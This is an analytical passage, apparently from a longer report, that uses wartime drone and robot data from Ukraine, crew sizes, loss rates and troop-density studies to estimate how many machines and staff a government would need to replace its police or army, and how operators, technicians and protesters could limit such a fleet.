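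Those lifetimes give an estimate of how many robots Ukraine needs. If each robot lasted 12 to 15 missions, October's 31,398 missions would use up 2,100 to 2,600 robots, or 25,000 to 31,000 over a year at that pace. If each lasted three or four missions, the yearly loss would be 94,000 to 126,000. Axe writes that Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands, which could cover the lower losses but probably not the higher. So Kupiansk is probably much worse than the average stretch of front. If the whole front became like it, Ukraine would have to run fewer missions even with its factories at full output.

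Figures for Russian losses are less consistent. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (2026) puts the total for the year at more than 3,000 by mid-September, including more than 500 in August. By late November the total had passed 4,000, but the General Staff's tally, which goes back to 2022, stood at only 3,213, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*. The General Staff may be counting only robots it considers destroyed. If so, at least a fifth of the robots hit in 2026 could have been repaired and returned to service.

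### How long humanoids run and last

Nobody has been able to test the four-year service life in the robot example. About 70% of the 54,000 humanoids in Counterpoint's counts were less than nine months old at the end of September 2026. A design fault that appears in the third year of use would so far have shown up in a few hundred machines at most.

Battery life is easier to measure, but most of the figures come from manufacturers. Unitree says its G1 runs for about two hours per charge. If recharging also takes two hours, the robot can work at most half the time. UBTECH claims its Walker S2 can change its own battery in about three minutes, which would raise that limit to nearly 98% for a robot with the same running time. The owner would need to buy spare batteries and keep them charged, and breakdowns would reduce working time further.

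Robots' performance in regular work is more informative. The AgiBot robots at the Zhuhai theme park work a third of all hours, or closer to 11% if all 300 take turns at the park's roughly 100 spots. They might be able to work more, since the park closes at night, but a police force would need to know whether they can before relying on them overnight.

In 2025 the American company Figure AI reported that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours during an eleven-month trial at a BMW car plant, and that the forearm failed more than any other part. This is the company's own account, but it describes work on a real production line. A robot that stood guard for 12 hours a day over four years would run for about 17,500 hours, or 14 times as long.

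Breakdowns reduce availability even when a technician can fix them. A robot that runs for 100 hours between faults and then waits 50 hours for repair loses a third of its working time, not counting time spent charging. Cutting the wait to 25 hours would improve availability as much as doubling the time between faults.

Small changes in these assumptions together make a large difference. If factories make 60,000 robots a year, and each lasts four years and is available half the time, 120,000 will eventually be at work at any hour. With a two-year life and availability of one third, that number falls to 40,000. Owners may also retire working robots because a new model does twice as much or because the maker has stopped supplying software and parts.

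### Losses against an unarmed population

Wartime loss rates are a poor guide to how long machines would last in police work. An FPV drone destroys itself when it attacks, and mines or enemy drones destroy most ground robots in Ukraine. A camera drone watching a city square flies home, and is lost mainly to crashes, weather and old batteries. If a country made 85,000 camera drones a year, 1% of the number of FPV drones in Firsov's estimate, and kept each for two years, it would have 170,000. A government could also keep FPV drones mostly as a threat. They would then sit in warehouses until their batteries aged or their radios became outdated, and one year of Ukrainian output would leave millions on hand instead of 700,000.

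The picture changes if people can jam or destroy the machines. If a machine has the same chance of being lost on every outing, then on average

*outings per machine = 1 ÷ chance of loss on each outing*

The Khartiia commander's figures work out to a loss rate of 7% to 8% per mission in the past and 25% to 33% near Kupiansk now. The table applies the same rule to hypothetical police robots that go out twice a day, assuming 60,000 are made each year and none wear out.

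| Chance of loss per outing | Average life | Steady fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 days | 82,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 50 days | 8,200 |
| 1 in 10 | 5 days | 820 |

A population that could destroy one robot in every hundred outings would thus do more to limit the fleet than any plausible shortage of motors. But it may not be able to. Ukraine's air force reported stopping more than 43,000 small Russian drones in October 2026. If Russia was using 4 to 5.5 million a year, that is only about 9% to 13% of a month's use, and stopping that many took an army with interceptors and electronic jammers. Defences can do far better against long-range drones, which have to cross a lot of hostile territory. Analysts believe that fewer than 10% of Ukraine's long-range drones and missiles get through Russian defences, according to an Associated Press report summarised in Ракурс's *Меньше 10% украинских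 БпЛА могут пробить российскую оборону, пишет AP* (2026). But Russia has radars and missiles that protesters lack.

Protesters have some advantages over soldiers at the front. They can get close to a humanoid and push it over, cover its cameras or block the door of the building where it charges. Jamming is harder for them, because jammers are illegal in many countries and a government could trace the signal. Jamming would also tend to reduce a drone's availability more than its service life, since a drone that loses its link may land safely and fly again the next day. Drones that steer themselves or trail a fibre-optic cable would be much less affected. Army units that changed sides would be a bigger danger to the fleet than any crowd, because they would bring jammers, interceptors and people trained to use them. Interceptors can also spread quickly once an army needs them, as *A war of drones*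 (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes in its account of Ukraine's response to the Russian attacks of 2026.

An average loss rate could also mislead a ruler by hiding sudden jumps in losses. In quiet times few people will smash a robot that is filming them, because they expect to be arrested. In a very large crowd each person's risk falls, and losses could go from almost nothing to thousands in a night. If a fleet of 240,000 lost a quarter of its robots during one uprising, replacing them would take the next year's entire output, leaving none to replace the 60,000 that wear out that year anyway.

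## The people each machine still needs

Even a ruler whose factories could replace every lost machine would need people to run the fleet. In Ukraine, most drones still need several people each. If every drone in the air needs its own crew, flying more of them takes more people who will follow orders.

### Crews at the front

An FPV drone usually has a team of three. In the Kyiv Post's *World’s Best Combat Drone Pilots*, a section commander lists a pilot, a spotter and a technician. RSI Europe, which trains drone teams, describes similar jobs. The pilot wears video goggles and flies the drone. The navigator leads the team, needs the most experience, and guides the pilot to the target, often while watching video from a reconnaissance drone. An explosives engineer arms the drone, sometimes out in the open. A team that relays its signal through another drone needs a second pilot, and a team that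 keeps moving needs a driver. A separate reconnaissance team of two or three people finds the targets.

RSI Europe warns that smaller teams work more slowly and make more mistakes. It estimates that keeping six FPV drones in the air takes six full teams and a coordinator. The company sells training, so it has a reason to make the work sound complicated, but Russian FPV teams are about the same size.

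A heavy bomber's crew can be equally small. The Unmanned Systems Forces' *Bomber Crew Operations* (2025) describes three men who fly one Vampire.

Long-range attack drones need less attention in flight because most of them follow a programmed route, so people are needed mainly to plan and launch the attacks. Reuters' *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit conducting deep strikes on Russia* (2025) describes a regiment of a few hundred people with its own analysts and engineers. Ukrainska Pravda's *They set targets deep inside Russia on fire* (2025) describes soldiers at one of the regiment's airfields preparing just over a dozen drones, which an officer considered a short night's work. An analyst told Michigan Public (2026) that Ukraine can now launch hundreds of long-range drones almost daily. That would be hard if each one needed its own pilot for hours.

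Ukraine publishes more about ground robots' missions than about their crews. People still have to load each robot, drive it remotely and repair it. If each crew of three completed one mission a day, October's 31,398 missions would have required about 3,000 people.

Crew sizes also leave out many staff. The clearest account of a whole unit covers Rubicon, the Russian defence ministry's elite drone centre. *What Russia’s Rubicon Drone Units Reveal About the Future of Massed Effects*, published by Inside Unmanned Systems, gives the authorised strength of one Rubicon detachment.

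| Part of the detachment | People |
|---|---|
| 30 teams with quadcopter FPV drones | 106 |
| 16 teams with fixed-wing FPV drones | 72 |
| 8 teams that find and strike distant targets | 69 |
| Reconnaissance | 35 |
| Defence against drones | 29 |
| Headquarters | 39 |
| Signals, maintenance, medical care, munitions and transport | 124 |
| Total | 474 |

That is almost nine people for each of the 54 strike teams. Many detachments have fewer in practice, because the centre has filled only about 5,000 of its 9,000 posts.

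Drones reduce the number of soldiers needed at the front. OSW cites Ukrainian military sources who say that about a dozen operators with enough drones can hold several kilometres of front where dozens of soldiers used to sit in trenches. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line increasingly held by machines. But the operators also depend on mechanics, drivers and planners, so the reduction across the whole army is smaller than the reduction in the trenches.

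### How large the drone forces have become

Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch of the military, set out in late October 2025 to grow from 15,000 people to 30,000, according to the Kyiv Post's *Ukraine’s Drone Forces Will Be Double-Trouble for Russia*. Their commander, Robert Brovdi, wanted to raise their share of the armed forces from about 2% to 5%. In 2026 the share was still only 2.5%, according to Radio Liberty, though the branch made 35% of the hits. By September it was recruiting for another new brigade, according to unofficial sources cited in Stanovych's *Second drone brigade in two months* (2026).

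Most Ukrainian drone crews serve outside the military's separate drone branch, and nobody has published a total for all crews. If the branch's 15,000 people make 35% of the hits and the other crews are equally productive, Ukraine has about 43,000 drone personnel. The true number should be higher, because the branch includes many of the best units and the other crews are probably less productive.

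Russia has more drone troops, at least by Ukrainian estimates. Brovdi put the number at 86,000 around New Year 2026 and 114,000 in early May, and expected 168,000 by the end of the year. He also warned that some of the figures may be inflated, according to *Russia plans to expand UAV units to a force of 168,000 troops* (Buderatskyi and Protz, 2026). Syrskyi's figures were similar, at 101,000 in April and a planned 165,500 by December, according to *Russia plans to increase its unmanned systems forces to 165,000 personnel* (Balachuk, 2026). Euromaidan Press reported in January that Syrskyi had mentioned almost 210,000 for 2030.

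These plans show little sign that more drones mean fewer people. Brovdi's figures imply that Russia's drone personnel will grow by 95% during 2026, while the Ukrainian General Staff expects Russia's FPV output to grow by about 70%. If both are right, Russia will have slightly more people per drone at the end of the year than at the start.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026) says that Rubicon's growth from 1,450 people in 2025 to about 5,000 lowered the quality of its recruits and strained its support. A Ukrainian sergeant told the Kyiv Post that a trainee needs about 90 days of combat flying to become a decent pilot. Because their skills are scarce, operators have some bargaining power. Ukraine's drone branch guarantees recruits a place in the unit or under the commander they choose, and welcomes soldiers who have deserted from elsewhere.

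### How many drones each person uses

The number of drones per person differs greatly between a single unit and a whole country. Two of the Russian cases come from the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia’s Drone Line Experiment* (2026), which describes how Russian commanders assigned drones to sectors of the front in 2025. The flight figures for the Ukrainian branch come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s drone forces aim to reach 5% of total military*.

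| Force | Drones or flights a month | People | Per person a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian group striking supply routes, 2025 | 16,800 drones allotted | 293 | 57 |
| Rubicon detachment at full strength | 13,800 to 20,700 FPV drones | 474 | 29 to 44 |
| Russia's Center grouping, 2025 | at most 120,000 FPV drones | 5,100 to 6,800 | 18 to 24 |
| Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, 2025 | 121,000 flights | 15,000 | 8 |
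| All Ukrainian drone units, 2026 | 708,000 FPV drones made | 43,000 or more | 16 or fewer |
| All Russian drone troops, 2026 | 608,000 FPV drones planned | 114,000 | 5 |

The Rubicon row is based on 46 FPV teams, each assumed to use 10 to 15 drones a day. The Center grouping had a limit of 4,000 FPV drones a day. A few months later it had about 1,700 crews of all kinds, which are counted in the table as three or four people each. Ukraine's flights include reconnaissance, and slightly under half were strikes.

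The national figures are lower partly because they include more support staff and the crews of other drones. The Ukrainian figure could be much lower than 16. Syrskyi said in June that Ukraine had a 1.5-to-1 advantage in FPV drones, according to ArmyInform's *Ukraine holds 1.5-to-1 FPV drone advantage over Russia* (2026). If Ukraine needed as many people per drone as Russia, it would have about 170,000 drone personnel and use about four FPV drones per person a month.

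Crews use their drones one after another, so the highest figure in the table doesn't mean that one person controls 57 drones at once. Giving a crew more drones lets it strike more often, but it can still be in only one place at a time. That may be enough in a war of attrition. A police force, however, needs machines on many streets at once, so the number of people per working machine matters more than the number of drones each person uses up.

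Crews could probably use more drones than they get. OSW estimated in 2025 that a Ukrainian brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month but needed about 2,500, and a pilot at the 2026 competition said there was no such thing as too many. Drone output can therefore rise for a while without more operators. Once every crew has all the drones it can fly, extra drones go into storage unless the army finds more people or automates some of the work.

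### What could bring the number down

**Automatic guidance** steers an FPV drone for the last few hundred metres of its flight, where jamming is most likely to cut the pilot's signal. In October 2025 OSW judged that the technology needed more development before wide use, because poor video made it hard for software to identify and follow a target. People at a command post still decided whether to strike, though Ukraine had begun testing drones that could find and attack vehicles by themselves.

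This kind of guidance reduces the need for people less than it seems to. If it raises the share of drones that succeed from 30% to 60%, the same crew destroys twice as many targets. But each drone still needs a crew to prepare it, launch it and choose the target. Armies also get round jamming by steering drones through fibre-optic cables, which saves no labour. Ukraine tried cables in 2023, dropped them in favour of AI, and returned to them in 2025 after Russia had used them with great success. About a fifth of the drones in the Russian supply-route group flew on cables.

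**One person supervising several machines** would save far more staff. The Chinese demonstration with 200 drones in January 2026 and the American competition that rewarded such control show that armies want it, but neither shows it working in combat. The saving depends on how much attention each machine needs. If each of 100 robots needs a person's attention for three minutes an hour, five supervisors can cope on average. In a hostile crowd, each robot might need 30 minutes an hour, which would require 50 supervisors. A ruler would then need ten times as many supervisors at a time when they are most likely to refuse orders.

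**Automatic stations** already let camera drones take off, land and recharge with nobody on site. DJI and Skydio sell these docks, and some American police departments use docks to send drones to emergency calls. A dock replaces the technician at the launch point but usually still leaves a pilot at a desk. It is no use for an FPV drone that explodes on its first flight. Rubicon's detachment has 46 people in maintenance and 26 handling munitions, and a recharging station would replace only a few of them.

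**Swarms** are groups of drones that share information and divide targets among themselves. OSW described Ukrainian work on them in 2025, and RSI Europe treats them as the development that would end the rule of one team per drone. Inside Unmanned Systems argues that autonomy and swarming are already reducing the number of people needed. But Rubicon's staffing has grown so far, with the authorised strength of a detachment rising from 149 in April 2025 to 474 in 2026. Some of that increase made detachments better able to supply themselves, so it isn't a clean measure of how much labour the drones need.

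The long-range drones come closest to what a ruler would want, because a small ground team can launch a dozen of them and they need little further help. This is possible because they attack fixed targets such as refineries, whereas the people police want to arrest move around.

### Remote control and repair of humanoids

Makers rarely publish how many of their humanoids people operate remotely. Indirect evidence suggests that remote operation is common. People guide the robots that record AI training data, and most teams in the Beijing half marathon did not use fully autonomous navigation. When 1X opened orders for its household robot Neo in October 2025, it offered buyers a remote operator for chores the robot had not yet learned.

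A remotely operated police robot would keep its operator out of danger, but it wouldn't reduce the number of people needed, because controlling one robot around the clock means employing almost five operators. It could change who those people are, though. The soldiers who wavered in Sudan stood within reach of the protesters. A remote operator sits in another city, or possibly another country, and has no neighbours in the crowd. The nine Ukrainian pilots who spoke to the Kyiv Post all said they slept well, and one called a hit "just a statistic". But they were defending their country against an invasion, so their answers are weak evidence of how operators would feel about firing on their own people.

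It is equally hard to establish how often a person has to step in. A robot dancing a fixed routine may need nobody for an hour, and Beijing's cleaning robot arrives with a human cleaner, but neither example shows how often a person would have to step in during police work.

The number of technicians is easier to estimate, given a fault rate:

*technicians per robot = running hours a year ÷ hours between faults × hours per repair ÷ hours a technician works a year*

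A fleet that needs only one person per hundred robots would have to be very reliable as well as autonomous. Suppose a robot runs 12 hours a day, has a fault every 100 hours, and takes four hours to repair. It needs about 44 repairs a year, or 175 hours of work, so a technician who works 1,800 hours a year can look after about ten robots. If faults come every 1,000 hours, one technician can look after about a hundred. The repair time and fault rates are invented.

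### Could the makers refuse?

Every operator relies on people further back. A Ukrainian Ground Forces official told Ukrinform in October 2026 that each strike seen on video takes a whole team to train the pilot, plan the mission and supply the equipment. By late summer 2025, the Unmanned Systems Forces' central warehouse held more than a million items of over 1,600 types, not counting drones.

Factories may need fewer people than the army does. Assuming an FPV drone takes two hours to assemble, 8.5 million of them take 17 million hours, or a year's work for about 9,400 full-time workers. This leaves out everyone who makes the motors, batteries and chips, many of whom work in China. Engineers also write and update the software, and data centre staff keep it running if the machines depend on remote computers.

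All these people could in principle stop work, as soldiers can refuse to fire. The effect would depend mostly on how soon the fleet needed them again. Data centre staff could disable, within minutes, robots that could not function without a connection. They might have almost no power over robots that run their software on board. Engineers could withhold updates, but the software already installed would usually still work.

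Technicians would have more leverage. If faults come at random and each one stops the robot, fewer than one robot in five would still work after two weeks without repairs when each averages one fault every 100 running hours. At one fault every 1,000 hours, about 85% would still work.

A strike by factory workers would take much longer to have an effect, unless an army was using up FPV drones at Ukraine's rate. The fleet of 240,000 robots that each last four years would still have 180,000 after a year without new ones.

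The argument that a finished fleet no longer needs its makers is largely right for a seizure of power. The confrontation in Sudan was over within a week, too soon for a factory strike to have reduced a fleet by much. The argument is much weaker for a ruler who means to stay for ten years, because the whole fleet would wear out at least twice in that time.

The workers who build these machines also face a less obvious choice than soldiers do. An officer ordered to shoot knows what refusing would prevent. A worker fitting a gear into a general-purpose robot may not know whether the robot will go to a warehouse or a police station, and can't easily tell whether workers at other plants will stop too. If workers refuse, the ruler might import robots or send existing ones to guard the factory. Guarding it would keep saboteurs out but wouldn't make skilled people work carefully.

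### A fleet of 100,000

The table shows what different ratios of people to machines would mean for 100,000 police robots that are available half the time. The ratios count everyone on the payroll, and the table assumes that everyone on duty supervises machines. The last column takes the number of officers whose work the robots would do, at about 1.2 per robot as in the earlier example, and subtracts the staff.

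| People per machine | Staff | On duty at any hour | Working robots for each person on duty | Officers replaced, less staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 200,000 | 41,000 | about 1 | −78,000 |
| One per ten | 10,000 | 2,050 | 24 | 112,000 |
| One per hundred | 1,000 | 205 | 240 | 121,000 |

At two people per machine, the fleet would need more staff than Russia plans to have in all its drone units at the end of 2026, and doubling the fleet would double the number of staff needed.

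Nearly all of the labour saving comes from reducing two people per machine to one per ten. Reducing this further to one per hundred replaces only 9,000 more officers, but it cuts the number of people whose loyalty the ruler needs from 10,000 to 1,000. Rubicon employed more than 1,000 people in 2025, and a ruler could personally choose that many. A ratio of one per hundred also requires each supervisor to handle about 240 working robots, more than the single operator directed in the Chinese demonstration, and leaves nobody for repairs.

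Whether the robots have 10,000 supervising staff or 1,000, a walkout by a tenth of the staff would leave a tenth of the robots unsupervised. That would take 1,000 people willing to refuse in the larger staff and only 100 in the smaller one, but the ruler would have had a much better chance of keeping those 100 people off the staff.

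## How many machines would replace a police force or an army

The figure of 100,000 police robots was only a round number. The number a real government would need depends first on how many people enforce its orders now.

### Police, internal troops and armies today

The United States had 751,989 full-time sworn police officers in October 2025, according to the FBI's *Officers Killed and Assaulted in the Line of Duty, 2025* (2026). The Council on Criminal Justice's *Policing* (2021, since updated) gives about 770,000 for 2024, but the FBI's regional figures for that year add up to 737,000. Agencies report to the FBI voluntarily, so the gap of 33,000 may mostly depend on which ones reported. The active army has about 450,000 soldiers. The country has no separate internal troops, though governors and the president can call out the National Guard.

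China's total depends on whether auxiliaries count as police. The encyclopaedia entry *Ministry of Public Security (China)* gives 1.9 million officers under that ministry. Chinascope cites the ministry for another 1.2 million auxiliaries, contract staff who help the police, at the end of 2024. They made up 46% of the front line, which implies a front line of about 2.6 million and half a million regular officers working elsewhere. The government is still investing in people, as the ministry plans to turn some auxiliaries into civil servants by 2027. Several experts see this as a way to tighten control as social risks grow.

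China also has the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force for internal security. War on the Rocks cites 2024 estimates by the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London of 500,000 armed police and 965,000 army personnel. The article calls these educated guesses because Beijing publishes so little. IndexMundi's *China Military and security service personnel strengths* gives higher estimates for 2020, with 600,000 to 650,000 armed police and 1.0 to 1.1 million army personnel.

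Russia has far more police relative to its population. The Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, counted 1.28 million sworn officers around 2017, or nearly 900 per 100,000 people. That number probably combines the interior ministry's roughly 900,000 police with the National Guard, an internal force that Vladimir Putin created in 2016. Outsiders usually estimate the Guard at 300,000 to 400,000. The size of the wartime army is uncertain, but a 2024 decree set the armed forces as a whole at 1.5 million service personnel.

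Singapore has about 10,000 regular police officers, not counting conscripts, according to its Ministry of Law. That is 170 per 100,000 people, compared with 360 in Hong Kong, 450 in London and 520 in Chicago.

| Country | Police | Internal troops | Army | Police per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 752,000 | none | about 450,000 | 220 |
| China | 1.9 million, plus 1.2 million auxiliaries | 500,000 to 650,000 | 965,000 to 1.1 million | 135, or 220 with auxiliaries |
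| Russia | about 900,000 | 300,000 to 400,000 | 1.5 million in all services | 890 with internal troops |
| Singapore | 10,000 | none | about 40,000 | 170 |

A 2010 United Nations report put the world median at about 300 police per 100,000 people in 2006, with medians of around 400 in West Asia and in eastern and southern Europe. Only four countries had fewer than 100. According to the report, some governments count people while others count budgeted posts, and some include customs officers, tax police or cadets. More recent comparisons are hard to find. Our World in Data's *Police officers per 1,000 people*, for example, ends in 2015.

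### The fleet formula

A machine can work more hours a year than a person, so a government might need fewer machines than it has officers. The number is

*machines = officers × hours each works a year ÷ (8,760 × availability × share of an officer's work a machine does per hour)*

A force of 700,000 officers, slightly fewer than the United States has, works 1.19 billion hours a year if each officer works 1,700. A machine that is available half the time works 4,380 hours a year. If it does as much in an hour as an officer (full parity), about 272,000 machines could do all the work, and each would replace about 2.6 officers. If it does a quarter as much, the same work would take about 1.09 million machines.

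Because the machines work longer hours than officers, with these numbers a government needs fewer machines than officers as long as each machine does at least 39% of an officer's work per hour. Availability matters just as much, and nobody has yet measured it over several years of police work. If machines were available only a third of the time, full parity would take 408,000 of them.

No police force or robot maker appears to have published a measurement of the share of an officer's work that a machine does per hour. This share would be hard to measure because "a quarter of an officer's work" can mean two different things. If a machine did every police job at a quarter of an officer's speed, 1.09 million machines could replace all 700,000 officers. If it did a quarter of the jobs as well as an officer and the rest not at all, 68,000 machines could take over the work of 175,000 officers,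 but the government would still need the other 525,000, however many more machines it bought.

Today's robots are closer to the second case, since some can watch a lobby but none can be trusted to arrest a struggling adult. Even that comparison probably overstates how much police work they could take over. An officer watching a street can also stop a fight there, so giving the watching to a machine doesn't free the officer completely.

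The number of officers is also an imperfect measure of the work that needs doing. In the UN data, countries with more police per head did not identify more suspects per head. The Council on Criminal Justice reports that the United States had 30 officers for every 1,000 serious crimes in 1980 and 107 in 2024. At the 1980 ratio, the crimes of 2024 would have required only about 218,000 officers. Most police work isn't about serious crime, so this doesn't show that the country has too many police, but a ruler who cared only about staying in power could leave much of that other work undone.

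Attacks would increase the number of machines needed. In 2025, American agencies with 653,044 officers reported 90,178 assaults on them, or 13.8 for every 100 officers, according to the FBI. In the more detailed reports, about 36% of assaults injured the officer. At the same hourly rate, robots that spent 2.6 times as many hours on duty would face about 36 assaults per 100 machines a year. If each assault were as likely to disable a robot as to injure an officer, assaults would disable about 35,000 machines a year in a fleet of 272,000. That is more than half the world's annual output of humanoids at the late-2026 rate. Many could be repaired, but people may also be more willing to hit a machine than a person.

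Small towns need spare machines as well. A town has to employ about five officers to keep one on duty at all hours. The formula replaces those five with two machines that take turns. If one has a serious fault, the town has no police for half of every day until a technician arrives. The same fault would matter little in a city with hundreds of machines.

### Protests

The formula assumes that work can be spread over the whole year, but during a mass protest the government needs its forces on the street at the same time.

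In an ordinary week, a force of 700,000 officers who each work 1,700 hours a year has about 136,000 on duty at any moment. A fleet of 272,000 machines, half of them available, also has about 136,000 on duty. In an emergency, the police can cancel leave and work 12-hour shifts, which puts up to 350,000 officers on duty around the clock. The real number would be lower, because this assumes detectives and desk officers go out too. The fleet would still have only 136,000 machines on duty, because they already run every hour they can.

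The number needed for a protest is therefore

*machines = officers needed at once ÷ (share of machines ready at once × share of an officer's work a machine does)*

A government that knew the date of a march could charge and repair its machines beforehand, so the share of machines ready for use could be much higher than the yearly average for a few hours. The table is based on the assumption that 90% would be ready in a short emergency and 50% in one that lasts days.

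| What the machines have to match | Machines at full parity | Machines at a quarter of an officer's work |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week, 136,000 officers on duty | 272,000 | 1.09 million |
| Emergency of a few hours, 350,000 on duty | 389,000 | 1.56 million |
| Emergency of several days, 350,000 on duty | 700,000 | 2.8 million |

In the long emergency, one machine replaces one officer even at full parity. The advantage of longer hours has gone completely.

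Chicago, for example, has about 14,000 officers and could put 7,000 on duty in an emergency. Under the ordinary formula, 5,400 machines would replace them, of which 4,900 could go out for a few hours but only 2,700 could stay out for days. The government could truck in machines from elsewhere if Chicago were the only city with protests, but it would have none to spare if every large city had protests on the same day. A protest movement facing machines would thus gain more from spreading to many cities than from drawing a larger crowd in one.

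So far the comparison assumes that every officer obeys. If only 39% of the 7,000 officers obeyed, the 2,700 machines would do as much work as the officers, and if fewer obeyed, the machines would do more. If each machine did only a quarter of an officer's work, the break-even point would be about 10%. A ruler who expected defections like those in Sudan might prefer a small, clumsy fleet to a large police force, even though the police would do the job far better when they obeyed.

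A government prepared to kill could clear a square with far fewer armed drones than it would need officers. Keeping the square clear is harder, and so is getting the people who fled to return to work.

### Troop density

Another way to estimate fleet size is to look at how many people past governments needed to control a population. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, Quinlivan (1995) compared the number of soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants in several countries. He argued that this ratio mattered more than the number of guerrillas, because most of the force has to protect and control ordinary people where they live. The last column below applies his ratios to a country of 340 million people, about the population of the United States, and uses the fleet formula to convert the number of soldiers and police into a number of machines.

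| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 people | Machines for 340 million people, at full parity |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations force in Cambodia, 1990s | 2.2 | 290,000 |
| American constabulary in occupied Germany | 2.2 | 290,000 |
| Ordinary American policing, 1990s | 2.3 | 304,000 |
| Indian campaign in Punjab, 1990s | 5.7 | 752,000 |
| American intervention in the Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 871,000 |
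| British campaign in Malaya, 1952 | 20 | 2.6 million |
| Northern Ireland | 20 | 2.6 million |

If each machine did a quarter of a person's work per hour, matching the Malayan ratio would require 10.6 million machines. Even that figure excludes Malaya's Home Guard of 210,000, some of whom were unarmed or inactive.

Despite its low ratio, the constabulary in Germany had enough people to keep order and control the black market. The UN force in Cambodia had the same ratio, but Quinlivan writes that it had no plausible ability to coerce or protect anyone by itself. Germany had just surrendered, while Cambodia's armed factions had not. A fleet that exactly replaced the American police would also have this ratio, so it would be enough only in a country where most people already obeyed the law.

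Brutality does not necessarily reduce the number of personnel a campaign needs. Critics accused the security forces in Punjab of hundreds of disappearances and summary executions, yet the campaign there still needed about 115,000 soldiers and police.

Later writers turned the ratio of 20 per 1,000 into a rule, though Quinlivan had called his cases "suggestive rather than definitive". The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency II* (2016) notes that he had only 13 cases. According to the Small Wars Journal, the American army nevertheless endorsed the rule in its 2006 counterinsurgency manual. The 2009 joint manual left out the number, and by 2014 revised versions of both manuals had dropped troop density altogether.

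Jeffrey Friedman tested such rules on 171 campaigns in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011). Denser forces tended to do better, but he found no support for 20 per 1,000, or any other number, as a threshold for success. The Dupuy Institute's *Force Ratios and Counterinsurgency III* (2016) lists other studies that found density matters, including a 2009 study by Goode, of the Center for Army Analysis. The Institute for Defense Analyses came to a similar conclusion in 2010 after examining 41 campaigns from a database compiled by the same army centre, so its study and Goode's are not fully independent.

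The Dupuy Institute's own analysis of 83 cases found instead that success depended on the number of government troops per insurgent. Governments with a ratio above ten to one almost always won, though some won with lower ratios. Quinlivan had quoted a British officer, Richard Clutterbuck, who called similar ratios a "dangerous illusion". The ratio is also of little use to a ruler facing unarmed crowds, because with no insurgents the required number of troops would be zero.

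A ruler at home may also need a less dense force than the foreign armies did in some of these cases. *Tailored Force Requirements for Counterinsurgency Strategies* finds that campaigns abroad needed denser forces than domestic ones, and that campaigns abroad that relied on coercion needed denser forces than those that tried to win people over. If the second finding also holds at home, a ruler who replaced popular support with machines would need more machines than the number of officers suggests.

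The density studies suggest that 272,000 machines is near the bottom of the plausible range for controlling a country the size of the United States against serious resistance, even if the machines were as good as people, though the studies can't give an exact fleet size. China manages with about 2.6 police, auxiliaries and armed police per 1,000 people, which is close to the bottom of Quinlivan's range, but most of its people don't actively resist.

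### Emergency calls that need no officer

Replacing part of a police force is more realistic than replacing all of it. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from American police departments that send drones to emergency calls. Chula Vista, California, began doing this in 2018. The drone often arrives before a patrol car, and the police can watch its video and decide whether anyone needs to go. The department's published totals suggest that roughly 20–25% of flights have made a patrol car unnecessary.

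Putting that fraction into the fleet formula would be a mistake. The department chooses which calls get a drone, and it is likely to choose those where a view from above helps. Calls that need no officer are also probably shorter than average, and officers do plenty of work that doesn't start with a call.

Suppose officers spend half their time on calls, drones could settle a fifth of those calls, and each of these would have taken an officer half as long as a typical call. Drones would then save 5% of officers' time, the equivalent of 35,000 officers in a force of 700,000, minus the people who fly the drones. The one-fifth figure is at the low end of Chula Vista's range, and both one-half figures are guesses.

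Drones also settle the wrong calls for a ruler who wants to depend on fewer people. A drone can replace an officer when there is nothing to enforce, for example when it finds that the suspected burglar is a neighbour or that the crashed car has driven away. If somebody has to be stopped, searched or taken away, an officer still has to go. The drone may make that officer more effective by following a suspect until the patrol car arrives, but the officer can refuse as easily as before.

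### Infantry in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides better evidence on armies. According to OSW, about a dozen drone operators can hold several kilometres of front. If they needed as much support as Russia's Rubicon detachments, the whole force would number about 35. Using it to replace 40 soldiers in the trenches would save about 5 people, and using it to replace 80 would save about 45. The true saving is probably larger, because these figures leave out the cooks, drivers and medics that infantry also need.

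Ukraine was also short of infantry, so it had little choice but to rely on drones. Its line has held in most places with fewer people in the trenches, but a full-strength army with the same drones might have held it better. Very small groups of attackers can also slip through the gaps between positions.

Firsov told RBC-Ukraine that Russian assault groups, which had 30 to 50 men early in the war, now had two to four. Brigade and battalion commanders watch screens that constantly show who is moving where, and an FPV drone can catch almost anyone. But Firsov said that Russia could take territory only with infantry assaults, which was why its losses had grown.

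Russia's casualties from drones stayed at around 30,000 a month for most of 2026, which supports the second part of his account. Drones have changed how attackers move, but there is no sign that they have reduced the number of soldiers needed to advance. If anything, an army attacking against drones loses more soldiers.

Infantry aren't always necessary for taking ground. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had taken a Russian position in the Kharkiv region with only drones and ground robots, and that the soldiers inside had surrendered to the machines. But a later Ukrainian attack with 28 armed robots failed, and successes without infantry are still rare.

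The front in Ukraine is also a limited guide for rulers who want to control a city with machines. Drones hold ground there by making it deadly to enter, and large parts of the front are almost empty of civilians. A government that did the same to its capital would lose its workers, taxpayers and open shops. Removing strikers from a power station is more like taking a trench than defending one, because somebody has to go in, get the people out and keep the turbines intact.

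The calculation for armies differs from the one for police forces because soldiers at the front can't go home after a shift. If a soldier works 12 hours every day, a machine that is available half the time works the same hours. Replacing one soldier then takes one machine if it does as much work per hour as the soldier, and four if each does a quarter as much.

Machines have a clearer advantage on long deployments, where troops take turns. Quinlivan calculates that an army with a third of its force deployed on six-month tours can give each unit 12 months at home between tours, so keeping one soldier in place takes three. Machines need repairs but no home leave, so at full parity one machine could replace all three. This would help most with garrisons in distant provinces, where soldiers from elsewhere have often held down the local population.

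### Fleets by country

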